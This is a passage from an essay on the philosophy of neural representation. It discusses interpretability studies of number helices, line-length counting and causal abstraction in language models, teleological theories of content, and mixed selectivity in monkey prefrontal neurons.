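| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 |
| *a* mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 4.77 |

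For addition, the helix has 86 percent of the full activation's effect and the polynomial has 37 percent. Magnitude alone is therefore not enough for addition, as expected for a task that needs an exact last digit. Two controls support the result. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, and removing the helix's directions from the activation damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation did.

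For division by 5, however, the helix and the polynomial tie at 4.55, or 83 percent of the full effect. All the numbers from 35 to 39 give the answer 7, so a readout of the magnitude that is accurate to within a few units can usually give the right answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested multiplication by 1.5 on even numbers, and there the helix does much worse than the nine components. This may be because the last digit of the answer depends on the residue mod 20 (12 gives 18, but 22 gives 33), and the helix has no circle of period 20. They conclude that the model may use additional structure for tasks other than addition.

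The parity row shows that these scores need careful interpretation. A smooth polynomial can't distinguish odd numbers from even ones, yet it scores 0.88, compared with 0.98 for the full activation. Most of this small effect therefore can't come from information about parity, and the helix's higher score is poor evidence that the model reads parity from the helix.

A language model computes a token's vector from that token and the ones before it. If the same text precedes "37 + 48" and "37 // 5", the vector for 37 is the same in both, because the model has not yet reached the operator. The vector therefore can't encode a digit in the addition and a magnitude in the division, and only the model's later use of it can differ.

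Under Harding's criteria, one vector can represent different variables relative to different tasks. We could also say that it represents the number throughout and that each task uses some aspect of the number. The patching results fit both descriptions. The second is more general, but it leaves out the useful finding that addition depends on the circles much more than division does. Stating which component affects which task keeps that finding and assumes less than giving the whole vector a single label.

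Kantamneni and Tegmark also describe how GPT-J uses the circles to add. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this into an answer. They call the method the Clock algorithm, because it adds numbers by adding angles. On the circle of period 10, 7 is at 252° and 8 is at 288°. These add up to 540°, which is the same angle as 180°, the position of 5, the last digit of 15. The same method works on the circle of period 5 and for parity, so the algorithm adds the last digits, the residues mod 5 and the parities at the same time.

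### Two routes to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024 without publishing its size, appears to find the last digit by a different method. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million "features", artificial units that each respond to a fairly recognisable kind of input. They traced which features drive which others on a given prompt, then tested what they found by changing features in the original model. For example, when Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they replaced its Texas features with California ones, and it answered Sacramento instead of Austin.

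When Claude adds 36 and 59, one group of features uses the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate a sum of about 92. Another group works with the last digits. One of its features responds to a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

This last-digit route resembles a lookup table, which needs no order among the values, as we saw with weekdays. If both accounts are right, GPT-J uses last digits as positions on a circle, while Claude uses them more like unordered labels, at least at this stage of the calculation. The two models' number vectors could have the same shape but different uses.

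Combining an approximate size with an exact last digit would also explain some of Llama's errors. If Claude's estimate for 36 + 59 were 88 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by exactly 10. So errors of 10 do not require a separate code for the tens digit. Levy and Geva's reading better explains errors of exactly 100 or 200, because under the other explanation the model would have to get the last two digits right while its estimate of the size was far off.

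When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. So a model's own account of its arithmetic doesn't reliably show which variables it uses. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the feature method gives them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they publish are successes.

### What is Claude counting?

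The same model provides a clearer case in which researchers separated rival variables. Much of the text language models learn from has lines of limited width. To continue such text, a model has to predict line breaks from tokens alone. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Its main example is a text 50 characters wide. The current line has reached 42 characters and the next word is "aluminum", which doesn't fit, so Claude starts a new line.

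The activations trace a curve that the researchers describe as encoding the number of characters in the line so far. At least two other variables are plausible: the number of tokens so far and the number of characters remaining. All three change together as a line fills up.

For a text of fixed width, the characters used determine the characters remaining. The researchers therefore wrapped the same prose to many widths, from 15 to 150 characters, so that a count of 42 leaves 8 characters at width 50 and 38 at width 80. They found one curve for the count, another for the width and a third for the characters remaining. Certain attention heads compare the count with the width by rotating the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full. Each has a different offset, and their combined output gives the characters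 remaining. Since the model computes a separate curve for the characters remaining from the other two, "characters remaining" is not a good label for the count curve.

The token count is harder to exclude because the model starts from something close to it. The first layer multiplies the number of tokens by about 4, their average length in characters, and corrects the result when the tokens are longer or shorter than average. Because of this correction, lines with the same number of tokens but different lengths get different positions on the curve, which would not happen if the curve encoded a rescaled token count. The result is still approximate, and probes that read the count after the second layer are typically off by about 5 characters. But we can explain why the estimate helps Claude break lines correctly only if we treat it as an estimate of characters, because the width of a line limits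 characters, not tokens.

Interventions confirm that the model uses the curve. Removing its six dimensions greatly worsened predictions of line breaks and had little effect on other tokens. In the "aluminum" text, replacing the activation for 42 characters with the average activation for other counts changed whether the model predicted a new line. This experiment alone could not show whether the curve encodes characters used or characters remaining, because with the width fixed at 50, lowering the characters used from 42 to 30 also raises the characters remaining from 8 to 20. The deciding evidence comes from the varied widths and the comparison inside the attention heads.

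The researchers also caused an error on purpose by inserting "@@" into ordinary prose. In files that list changes to computer code, this sequence marks the start of a section, so a model may have to count from there instead of from the last line break. In the altered prose, the attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to "@@", and the model got worse at predicting new lines. Most of the 180 two-character sequences they tried had only a moderate effect.

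This looks like the kind of misrepresentation Harding asks for, because the count is wrong and the decision is wrong in a corresponding way. But the disjunction problem reappears, since someone could say that the curve encodes "characters since the last line break or the last '@@'", which would make the count correct. To call the count an error, we need to say that the model should be counting characters in the line, again because that is the count that puts its line breaks in the right places.

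Probes and patching can only assess variables that researchers have thought of. In the study, the researchers first tried to find the mechanism with these methods alone and made little progress. They later realised that they had been probing for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width.

### Swapping parts between rival programs

We can also start with several complete programs and ask which one a network follows. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with very small networks that they trained from scratch. A network sees between 1 and 20 demonstration tokens, then a signal, and must produce the same number of response tokens before it stops. Three programs solve the task:

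- Up-Down keeps one count, which rises during the demonstration and falls during the response.
- Up-Up keeps separate counts of demonstrations and responses, and stops when they are equal.
- The third program keeps no running count. At each step it goes back over the whole sequence, adding 1 for every demonstration and subtracting 1 for every response.

All three produce the same output, so we can't tell them apart by their behaviour, but we can by swapping part of the network's state. Suppose a network has seen five demonstrations and produced two responses. We replace part of its state with the same part from another run, where it has just seen a seventh demonstration. If that part holds Up-Down's single count, the network should produce seven more responses. If it holds Up-Up's count of demonstrations, the network should produce five more, because it has already produced two.

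The researchers used distributed alignment search to find the right part of the state. This method learns new axes for the activation space so that swapping values along some of them has the effect the program implies. In the original version, the new axes must be at right angles to one another. With this restriction, recurrent networks (which update one state as they read each token) fitted Up-Down better than Up-Up when demonstrations and responses used different tokens.

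When both phases used the same token, neither program fitted well. Grant and colleagues then allowed axes at other angles, and the swaps succeeded over 95 percent of the time for both Up-Down and Up-Up. The count in Up-Down equals the difference between the two counts in Up-Up, so a map that can mix variables can construct one program's count from the other's. The looser maps still fitted some programs better than others, but these two could no longer be told apart.

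The swaps also exposed a misleading correlation. In one 20-neuron network, two neurons visibly tracked the count, but swapping both gave the intended result only 40 percent of the time, and the failures followed no consistent pattern. The count was spread over many neurons, so these two alone did not determine it.

In transformers with two layers, by contrast, replacing the whole latest state after the first layer left the network's behavior unchanged in about 96 percent of cases. The network was recomputing the total from the earlier tokens at every step, as the third program does. Even if one could decode a running count from that latest state, the network would not be relying on it.

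Even in the strict version of the method, no swap can distinguish a program from its infinitely many variants with the same causal structure. For instance, a variant of Up-Down could add 1 to its count and subtract it again at every step. Grant and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not try to tell such variants apart.

### Moving along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether the shape of an activation manifold affects what a model does. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They fitted the activation curve as described earlier, using one average for each possible answer after layer 28. They did the same with the model's outputs, treating each list of probabilities as a point in a second space. They then compared the distances between values in the two spaces:

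| Concept | Correlation, measuring along the activation curve | Correlation, measuring straight across |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, especially for letters and ages. The researchers drew both curves through the points in the known order of the values. The length between two points on a curve is the sum of the steps between them. If the steps are roughly equal, the length depends mostly on the number of steps, which is the same on both curves. Two curves drawn through the ages in the same shuffled order could therefore also have highly correlated lengths.

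Their interventions are stronger evidence. They moved the activation from one value to another, either along the curve or in a straight line, and recorded the model's answers on the way. Along the curve, most of the probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours and sometimes went to words that are not days. By their measure, the outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than those along the straight line.

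They also worked backwards, choosing a path through the outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the path they found matched the activation curve with an *R*² of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages the match was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. The shape of the manifold therefore affects the readout, which the earlier comparisons of distances could not show. We can't assume this without a test, because Cacioli found that the layer with the clearest magnitude geometry had little effect on answers.

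The researchers chose the variable before they drew the curve, so the method does not show which variable the curve encodes. They grouped "two days after Monday" with "three days after Sunday" because the answer to both is Wednesday. Grouping the same activations by starting day would have given different averages. A label that forms the same groups, such as position in a seven-step cycle, would give the same curve and results. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that using their method requires knowing in advance how the values of a concept relate to each other.

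### When the map does the work

Every one of these interventions depends on a map that says which part of an activation corresponds to which variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain what such a map has to achieve. A network implements an algorithm if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states, and its interventions into interventions on the algorithm, so that:

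translation of (network's result after a change) = algorithm's result after the translated change

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when intervening on the network's activations changes its answer as the matching intervention on the algorithm would. For example, suppose we translate one part of an activation as "units digit 7". The translation passes this test if replacing that part with the part for 8 changes the network's answer in the same way that changing the digit to 8 changes the algorithm's answer. Geiger and colleagues note that what a state represents depends on the algorithm it takes part in, so a loose standard for translation may allow too many claims about representation.

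Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map may be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The main assumptions are that no two inputs share an activation and that, at every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.

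A sufficiently complex map, like an unrestricted decoder, can compute any variable from the activation. After a swap, it can also produce an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The intervention can therefore succeed even when the map, rather than the network, computes the variable.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice as well as in theory. They used Pythia language models from 2023, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names, then uses it to choose one. With a complex map, swaps had the intended effect almost every time in untrained networks with random weights. The maps also worked, though less well, on trained models too small to do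 the task.

A near-perfect result from an intervention therefore means little until we know which maps the researcher allowed. This problem weakens the helix experiments less, because Levy and Geva's probes are linear and Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula has only nine terms. A helix fitted to shuffled numbers failed, whereas an unrestricted map could have succeeded even with the shuffled order.

### Which maps should count?

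The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, a complex map succeeded at every stage of training. A linear map came close to perfect success only in the fully trained model, and its progress roughly followed the model's own. This suggests that the linear map was detecting something the model had learned. But it sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favour linear representations here, but say they cannot justify this formally. The restriction would also miss any variable that a network encodes non-linearly. Grant and colleagues found that linear maps can still fit two rival programs unless the maps' axes are also at right angles.

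A researcher could instead penalise complexity, and prefer a simple map that works fairly well to a complicated one that works perfectly. But there is no agreement on how much performance to give up for simplicity, and nobody settled the same question for probes.

Testing the map on new cases seems more promising. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with some names, and it failed on sentences with others. Their proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn one that works beyond its training examples. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to address these problems. For the number helix, a researcher could train a map on additions with some numbers and test it on subtractions with others. They could also test it on other models. No language model in these experiments came out after 2024, and those whose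 size is public have at most about eight billion parameters.

Wurgaft and colleagues propose a further restriction, using only positions on a curve fitted to naturally occurring activations. This excludes maps that rely on activations no input would produce, but the researcher must still choose which activations to average together.

These restrictions can all eliminate contrived variables, and some can eliminate serious candidates, but they do much less to separate the units digit from the pair of residues mod 2 and mod 5. Linear maps can pick out the plane of period 10, and they can also pick out the parity direction together with the plane of period 5. Both descriptions are simple and extend to every whole number. Geiger and colleagues show that any one-to-one recoding of a model's variables gives a second model that predicts the same effect for every intervention, once we translate the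 interventions too. For example, adding 5 to the units digit is the same change as switching parity and keeping the residue mod 5. So when Llama answers 370 instead of 375, the result supports both descriptions equally.

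## Can the way a model was trained settle the variable?

Interventions show what a network does now, but on teleological theories, content depends on history. A state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to track, and it is in error when it fails to track that. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the need to explain such errors is one of the main reasons for including history in a theory of content. Neural networks suit this approach because researchers can retrain a network with one thing changed.

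### Gradient descent as selection

Training changes a network's weights in many small steps. At each step, an algorithm runs the network on some examples, measures its error as a number called the loss, and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare this process to natural selection. Arrangements of weights that reduce the loss tend to stay, as useful traits do in animals. An arrangement's function is its role in reducing the loss.

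Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that selection requires neither a population nor reproduction. This would answer an obvious objection to the comparison, that training usually involves only one network. One of his examples, from Karen Neander, is a lottery ticket with seven numbers between 1 and 30. Redrawing all seven until they match the winning numbers takes about 22 billion attempts, while keeping each correct number and redrawing only the others takes about 80. The second method builds on its successes even though there is only one ticket. On Arthur's account, selection requires that a system varies, that some of its states last longer than others, and that each state resembles recent ones. Training meets all three conditions because random batches of examples make the weights vary, gradients shrink as the loss approaches a minimum, and a small learning rate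 keeps each step short.

Mutations are also random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss. Arthur points out that animal breeders direct variation too, and we still call what they do selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that both processes give a system a goal, along with normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. These replies seem good enough for assigning functions. Researchers can even use the gradient to measure how much a small change in any part would have helped at the time, which biologists can rarely do.

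### Selecting one component of a vector

The loss measures the performance of the whole network, so we need to say how training could select one part of an embedding. Suppose the part of a number's vector with period 10 is

*A* × [cos(2π*n*/10) *u* + sin(2π*n*/10) *v*]

where *n* is the number, *u* and *v* are fixed directions, and *A* is the strength of the component. If a larger *A* would have reduced the loss, gradient descent increases *A*. Many researchers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the simplest version, *A* then stays constant only when

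reduction in loss per unit increase in *A* = λ*A*

where λ sets the strength of the decay. A component that stops helping therefore fades. This gives "selected for" a fairly exact meaning: training selected the component if *A* grew, or held out against decay, because it reduced the loss.

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, followed this process in small networks that learned to add on a clock with a prime number of hours. The random initial vectors contain a little of every possible circle. During training, three to five circles grow and the rest shrink almost to nothing. Circles that start out stronger survive more often, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial strength and survival rate. The network learns circles because they are useful for the task, but any of them would work, since each gives every hour its own place. Chance differences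 in initial strength therefore help explain which ones survive.

Even when a component has reduced the loss, we still need to know which variable made it useful. If we extend Neander's test beyond perception, we answer this by finding what the component responds to. The network looks up "37" as a whole, without processing its last character separately. The rows for 7, 17 and 27 share a place on the circle because training moved each one there separately. On this test, the component at that place means something like *one of the tokens "7", "17", "27" and so on*.

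Millikan's test depends on the conditions under which the readout succeeded in the past. If the readout was adding numbers, it succeeded when the component matched the last digit, but if it was predicting which numbers people write most often, it succeeded when the component matched how common the number was. To apply her test, we have to find out what the component helped the network do during training.

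### Changing the training text

Fu and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They trained several transformers, each with about 300 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of web text, removing one kind of information about numbers in each run. They then tested how well a linear probe could recover a number's residue mod 10 from its embedding.

| Change | κ for the residue mod 10 |
|---|---|
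| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight number tokens can interact | 77.2 |
| The model sees 64 tokens at a time | 72.0 |
| No two number tokens can interact | 45.0 |
| The model sees two tokens at a time | 40.6 |
| Numbers come from other documents, in their original order | 28.8 |
| Each number is drawn at random, in the usual proportions | Chance |

The Fourier peaks were almost the same in every case, even with random numbers, where they can only reflect how common each number is. The network did not learn these peaks in order to use the last digit.

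The network may still have learned the pattern for some use. These models also use the embedding table to produce the output, scoring each number by the dot product of its vector with the final activation. If the numbers in the text are random, the best the network can do is give each one a probability equal to its frequency, and vectors that reflect frequency help it do so. On Millikan's test, this part of the pattern would therefore represent how common a number is, though a researcher who saw only the peak might have called it a code for the units digit.

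There is better evidence that the separable residues represent last digits, because they depend on context. Apart from the random draw, detaching numbers from the words around them reduced separability the most, and other numbers in the same passage also contributed to it. But the experiments identify only the data that produce the residues, not what the network uses them for. For example, prices often end in 99 and the names of decades end in 0, so a network might learn to separate last digits to predict such text without ever doing addition.

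Fu and colleagues also took the networks from the first and last rows of the table and trained them further on sums of six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The network first trained on normal text learned much faster. This suggests that its vectors were useful for addition, though it had also learned many other things about numbers that the comparison network could not have. But vectors can be useful for addition without having been selected for it. The residues may be what biologists call an exaptation, a trait that arose for one reason and later served another.

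### Learning from sums alone

The purpose is clearer if a network learns nothing but addition. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, and counted only errors in the answer. The tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits, so the network has to produce each group of the answer separately:

group in the answer = (group in *a* + group in *b* + carry) mod 1000

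If the last three-digit groups of two numbers are 617 and 905, they add up to 1,522, so the network must write 522 and carry 1. Here 522 is the sum's residue mod 1000, which also fixes its residues mod 2, 5 and 10, because all three divide 1000. Linear probes recovered these residues almost perfectly in networks trained with either of two common optimizers (rules for turning gradients into steps). In another test, on six-digit sums, the residues appeared when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. Both addition itself and the way the tokenizer divided the numbers therefore led the network to learn residues.

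The researchers then changed the base. A network that learned to add in base 10 had separable residues mod 2, 5 and 10, and one that learned in base 15 had separable residues mod 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues give the same explanation as for the base 10 periods. Addition mod 15 splits into addition mod 3 and mod 5, but addition mod 16 has no such split because 16 is a power of 2.

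This experiment bears on the hardest pair of labels to separate, the units digit and the residues mod 2 and mod 5. No number can separate them, but a change of base can show whether having a last digit is enough to produce the pattern. A network also needs the last digit to add correctly in base 16, so if training simply favoured a code for the last digit, we might expect one there too. The code appeared only in bases where the last digit splits into smaller residues, which is some evidence that the residues matter to how networks learn it. The evidence is not strong, because 16 is the only base tested where the digit doesn't split this way, and bases such as 9 and 14 would make a fairer comparison. Even a clear result would only explain how the code arises, since the network trained in base 10 still has components for both the digit and the residues.

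### When the training data fit several variables

Fu and colleagues also trained networks on all sums of two numbers that come to at most 999, with every number a single token. There are about 500,000 such sums, and they are compatible with at least three operations:

| Sum | Ordinary addition | Addition mod 1000 | Addition mod 1111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 617 + 305 (in the data) | 922 | 922 | 922 |
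| 617 + 905 (not in the data) | 1,522 | 522 | 411 |

The operations differ only for sums that the network never saw, so training could not reward one over the others. The networks differed greatly. With one optimizer, their embeddings had peaks at periods that matched none of the usual residues. With the other optimizer, one network memorised the training sums and later began to solve new ones, while another that differed only in its random seed never solved new ones.

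Data that include the wrap-around constrain the result more. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared networks that learned to add mod 31 under two different learning rules. For both rules and every seed, a trigonometric formula fitted to the training pairs gave the right answer for every new pair. However, the output scores of networks with the same rule but different seeds had a correlation of only 0.45. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, also shows that a single neuron trained on modular addition need not settle on one frequency.

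Suppose a network trained on sums up to 999 turned out to use a circle with 1,111 places. Researchers could discover this by pushing its activations past 1,000 and seeing where the answers wrapped round. A defender of the historical view would then have two options. They could say that the circle's content is indeterminate between the three readings, because training rewarded them equally, or they could count the whole path of training, including the random seed, as part of the relevant history. The second option lets luck help determine content, but the point of appealing to selection was to distinguish what a state is for from what it does by luck.

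The units digit and the pair of residues are harder to separate by training history, because each determines the other. Training that rewarded a network for getting one right also rewarded it for getting the other right. Fodor raised the same problem about the frog, and *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also discusses it. Training might still favour one way of storing the information. For instance, if carrying is easier with digits in order, the gradient could strengthen the circle of period 10 more than the others. But this would be a fact about the vehicle, and it would settle the content only if we already accepted that the form of a code determines what it is about.

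Philosophers have proposed many ways for teleological theories to choose between such candidates, and Artiga reports a consensus that none is convincing. Karl Bergman argues that defenders of these theories should seriously consider accepting that the indeterminacy is real, much as we accept that some words are vague.

### Does a shape that comes from word statistics have a content?

Some manifolds appear even in systems that learn no task beyond predicting which words occur together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why with word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words near it. The method in effect starts from a table that compares how often each pair of words occurs together with how often they would do so by chance:

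table entry for words *i* and *j* ≈ log(*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*)))

It then stores the table's strongest eigenvectors, the patterns that multiplication by the table rescales but does not otherwise change.

Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on the number of months between them. Then each row of the 12-by-12 table of these frequencies is the row above it, shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves, and a cosine and a sine of the same period are equally strong, so together they place the months on a circle. Because months close together in the year occur together most often, the strongest waves have a period of one year. The months therefore form a circle in calendar order, even though nobody trained the system to answer questions about the calendar. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane,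 2026) extends the proof to other kinds of symmetry, which produce other shapes.

This explains less about numbers. If the rate at which two numbers occur together fell smoothly with the distance between them, the slow waves would be the strongest and nothing would stand out at period 10. Distance alone might account for the gradual bend of the number helix, but the faster circles require text in which some last digits are used differently from others.

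The month circle comes from word counts, but those counts depend on the time of year, which affects what people write about. Karkada and colleagues deleted from the table every entry for a pair of months, and the months still formed a circle in the right order because of their links to other words. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, whereas the words "one" to "seventeen" were not. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that such indirect links can be enough for representation, since most people can think about enriched uranium although they know it only from what others have said.

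The link shows that the circle carries information about the time of year, but a historical theory also requires that training favoured the circle for carrying it. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes statistical encodings, which compress patterns in data, from states that have content in a stronger sense. For a state to have this stronger content, later processing must be sensitive to what the state is about, and the state must be capable of being wrong by the system's own standards. Word2vec has no later layers, and its vectors only help to predict neighbouring words, but later layers in a language model can use the same kind of circle to work out dates. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that training a network to predict words can also favour representing the world, if doing so improves its predictions. So the fact that a shape comes from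 word statistics doesn't settle whether it has content.

The word "May" is also a common verb, so its word counts fit the calendar badly, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they tested the circle with the deleted entries. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the months in a language model form a better circle with each layer. This suggests that the later layers move the word to a place that suits its meaning in context, instead of just keeping the raw word counts. The model could have learned to do this from statistics about longer phrases, so the better circle doesn't show that the model represents the time of year rather than a pattern in text.

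### A copy with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a person. Landau and Keren use this story, known as Swampman, to ask whether an artificial system needs the right kind of past. We can similarly imagine a faulty disk that happens to fill with GPT-J's weights. The copy would add 37 and 48 exactly as the original does, and every probe and intervention would give the same result. But since nothing selected its weights, the historical view implies that its helix encodes nothing. The view doesn't imply this for a downloaded copy, because GPT-J's training explains its weights.

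Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they acquire it as Swampman learns from feedback and develops stable ways of succeeding. This reply works less well for a network whose weights never change after the accident, since such a network can't learn from feedback in this way. One could say that people select the copy when they keep using it because it adds well, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* allows that people's choices in designing an artefact may count as selection. But then the helix would gain its content without any change in the network.

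Other theories avoid the problem by leaving history out. *Representation in large language models* gives four conditions that together are enough for representation: a state carries information about a feature, the system can use that information, doing so makes its behaviour robust, and the state plays a part in the mechanism. The accidental copy meets them as soon as it exists. This approach seems better for explaining how the copy adds, since its past makes no difference to that. There is a stronger case for including history when we ask whether an answer is a mistake. If the copy answers 84, we can't say that it failed to do what it was trained to do, because it was never trained.

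A milder kind of accident happens in real networks. Ding and colleagues fixed the embeddings of some networks at their random starting values and trained only the later layers. If the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are numbers to embed, they almost certainly contain perfect circles, which one can find by projecting them onto suitable planes. The networks did much better once the vectors had that many dimensions. No selection shaped these vectors, so their own history gives them no content. Millikan's approach can still assign them content, because training shaped the layers that use them.

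### When the use changes

Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on new data, raises a different difficulty. One example is the network that learned its residues from ordinary text and then learned to add. If the original selection determines the content, the network's period-10 component still encodes whatever helped it predict text, even when the network uses the component only for sums. It seems more reasonable for the content to depend on whatever has recently kept the component in place. Weight decay provides a mechanism for this, because it shrinks a component that no longer reduces the loss. But the content could then change during fine-tuning while the vectors hardly moved.

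There is also no clear moment when the content begins. The later layers of a new network are random, so at first no readout exists that could use a component. In the networks that Fu and colleagues trained on text, the peaks and the separable residues both grew gradually. To find out when a readout began to use the residues, or when it changed what it used them for, researchers would need to patch copies of the network saved at different stages of training. A historical account of content therefore depends on the same interventions as an account based on present use, and those interventions cannot distinguish the units digit from the pair of residues at any stage.

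## Can one manifold encode several variables at once?

Training history doesn't settle whether the helix encodes the units digit or the pair of residues, and neither did decoding, geometry or interventions. Perhaps it encodes both, and magnitude as well, so we don't have to choose. Neuroscientists often describe groups of neurons as encoding several variables at once. But Hacohen and Vishne argue in *Neural Representations Without Original Content* that if one vehicle has several contents, what it represents depends partly on what researchers choose to look at.

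### Motion and colour in the same neurons

Their main example is an experiment that Mante and colleagues published in 2013. Two macaque monkeys watched a field of flashing red and green dots, some of which drifted together to the left or right. Depending on a cue, the monkeys reported either the main direction or the main colour by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex, where most neurons responded to some mixture of motion, colour, the cue and the monkey's choice.

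The mixture comes apart if we treat the activity of all the neurons as one point in a space with an axis for each neuron, much like a network's activation space. Hacohen and Vishne illustrate this with two neurons whose firing rates depend on motion *X* and colour *Y*:

*n*₁ = (*X* + *Y*)/2  and  *n*₂ = (*X* − *Y*)/2

If the rates are 2 and 1, their sum gives *X* = 3 and their difference gives *Y* = 1, but neither rate alone determines either variable. Mante and colleagues found directions like these for motion, colour and choice, roughly at right angles to one another. The neurons encoded both motion and colour whichever one the monkey had to report, and the irrelevant one still slightly influenced its choices.

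Hacohen and Vishne conclude that a single state of these neurons represents both motion and colour. The number helix looks similar, since its components also lie mostly at right angles to each other.

### Does representing one thing exclude representing another?

Their argument compares representation to legal marriage. In most countries marriage, unlike friendship, is exclusive, so being married to one person rules out being married to anyone else. They hold that representation is also exclusive, so that to represent *X* is to represent only *X*. Someone could still have two spouses if each marriage were valid in a different country. Similarly, they argue, one set of neurons can have two contents only if each content holds relative to something that excludes the other, such as one biological function or one downstream effect.

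But both functions exist, and nothing in nature singles out one of them. In their words, "Mother Nature doesn't really do localizations". They conclude that researchers' interests help determine the content, because a researcher can attend to one function at a time.

The claim that representation is exclusive rests mainly on a point about error. A neuron that fires at green dots moving left misrepresents them if its content is "red", but represents them correctly if its content is "red or moving left". The two contents therefore differ, but this doesn't show that one vehicle can't have two sets of correctness conditions. An arrow on a weather map can show the wind's direction by the way it points and the wind's speed by its length. If the wind is stronger than the arrow's length indicates, the arrow still shows the direction correctly but shows the speed incorrectly. Hacohen and Vishne themselves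 allow that neurons may misrepresent one feature while representing another correctly.

They also mention the well-known drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. People can't see both at once, which suggests a stronger kind of exclusivity, but the two readings compete because the same lines have to be either ears or a beak. The direction of the dots and their colour don't compete in this way.

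Even if representation is exclusive, I think the last step of the argument is the weakest. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track. Neither description is privileged, yet both are true whether or not anyone is thinking about them. The same goes for the two marriages. A researcher who attends to one function chooses which fact to report, but it doesn't follow that the choice makes it a fact.

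Hacohen and Vishne could answer that naturalistic theories were supposed to show that a state represents *X* without qualification, not just relative to a function. This objection is fair against some theories but has less force against Millikan's, which already ties content to a particular consumer.

### How many vehicles are there?

Another reply is that motion and colour have different vehicles, even though they share all their neurons. The philosopher Nicholas Shea counts two vehicles in the monkeys' neurons, one for the cue and a two-dimensional one for the dots. Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, asks why we shouldn't instead count two vehicles for the dots, or one three-dimensional vehicle for everything. Each neuron contributes to all of these variables, so we can't use anatomy to choose between these counts.

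Burnston proposes counting vehicles by their effects. Two contents have distinct vehicles if changes in them affect the system's dynamics differently and those effects help it perform its task. Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network on the monkeys' task and gave it brief pulses of input. When the task was to report motion, a pulse of motion caused a lasting shift in the network's state towards one of the choices. A pulse of colour shifted the state only briefly. When the task was to report colour, the pattern reversed. By Burnston's rule, motion and colour therefore have separate vehicles, rather than one vehicle with two contents.

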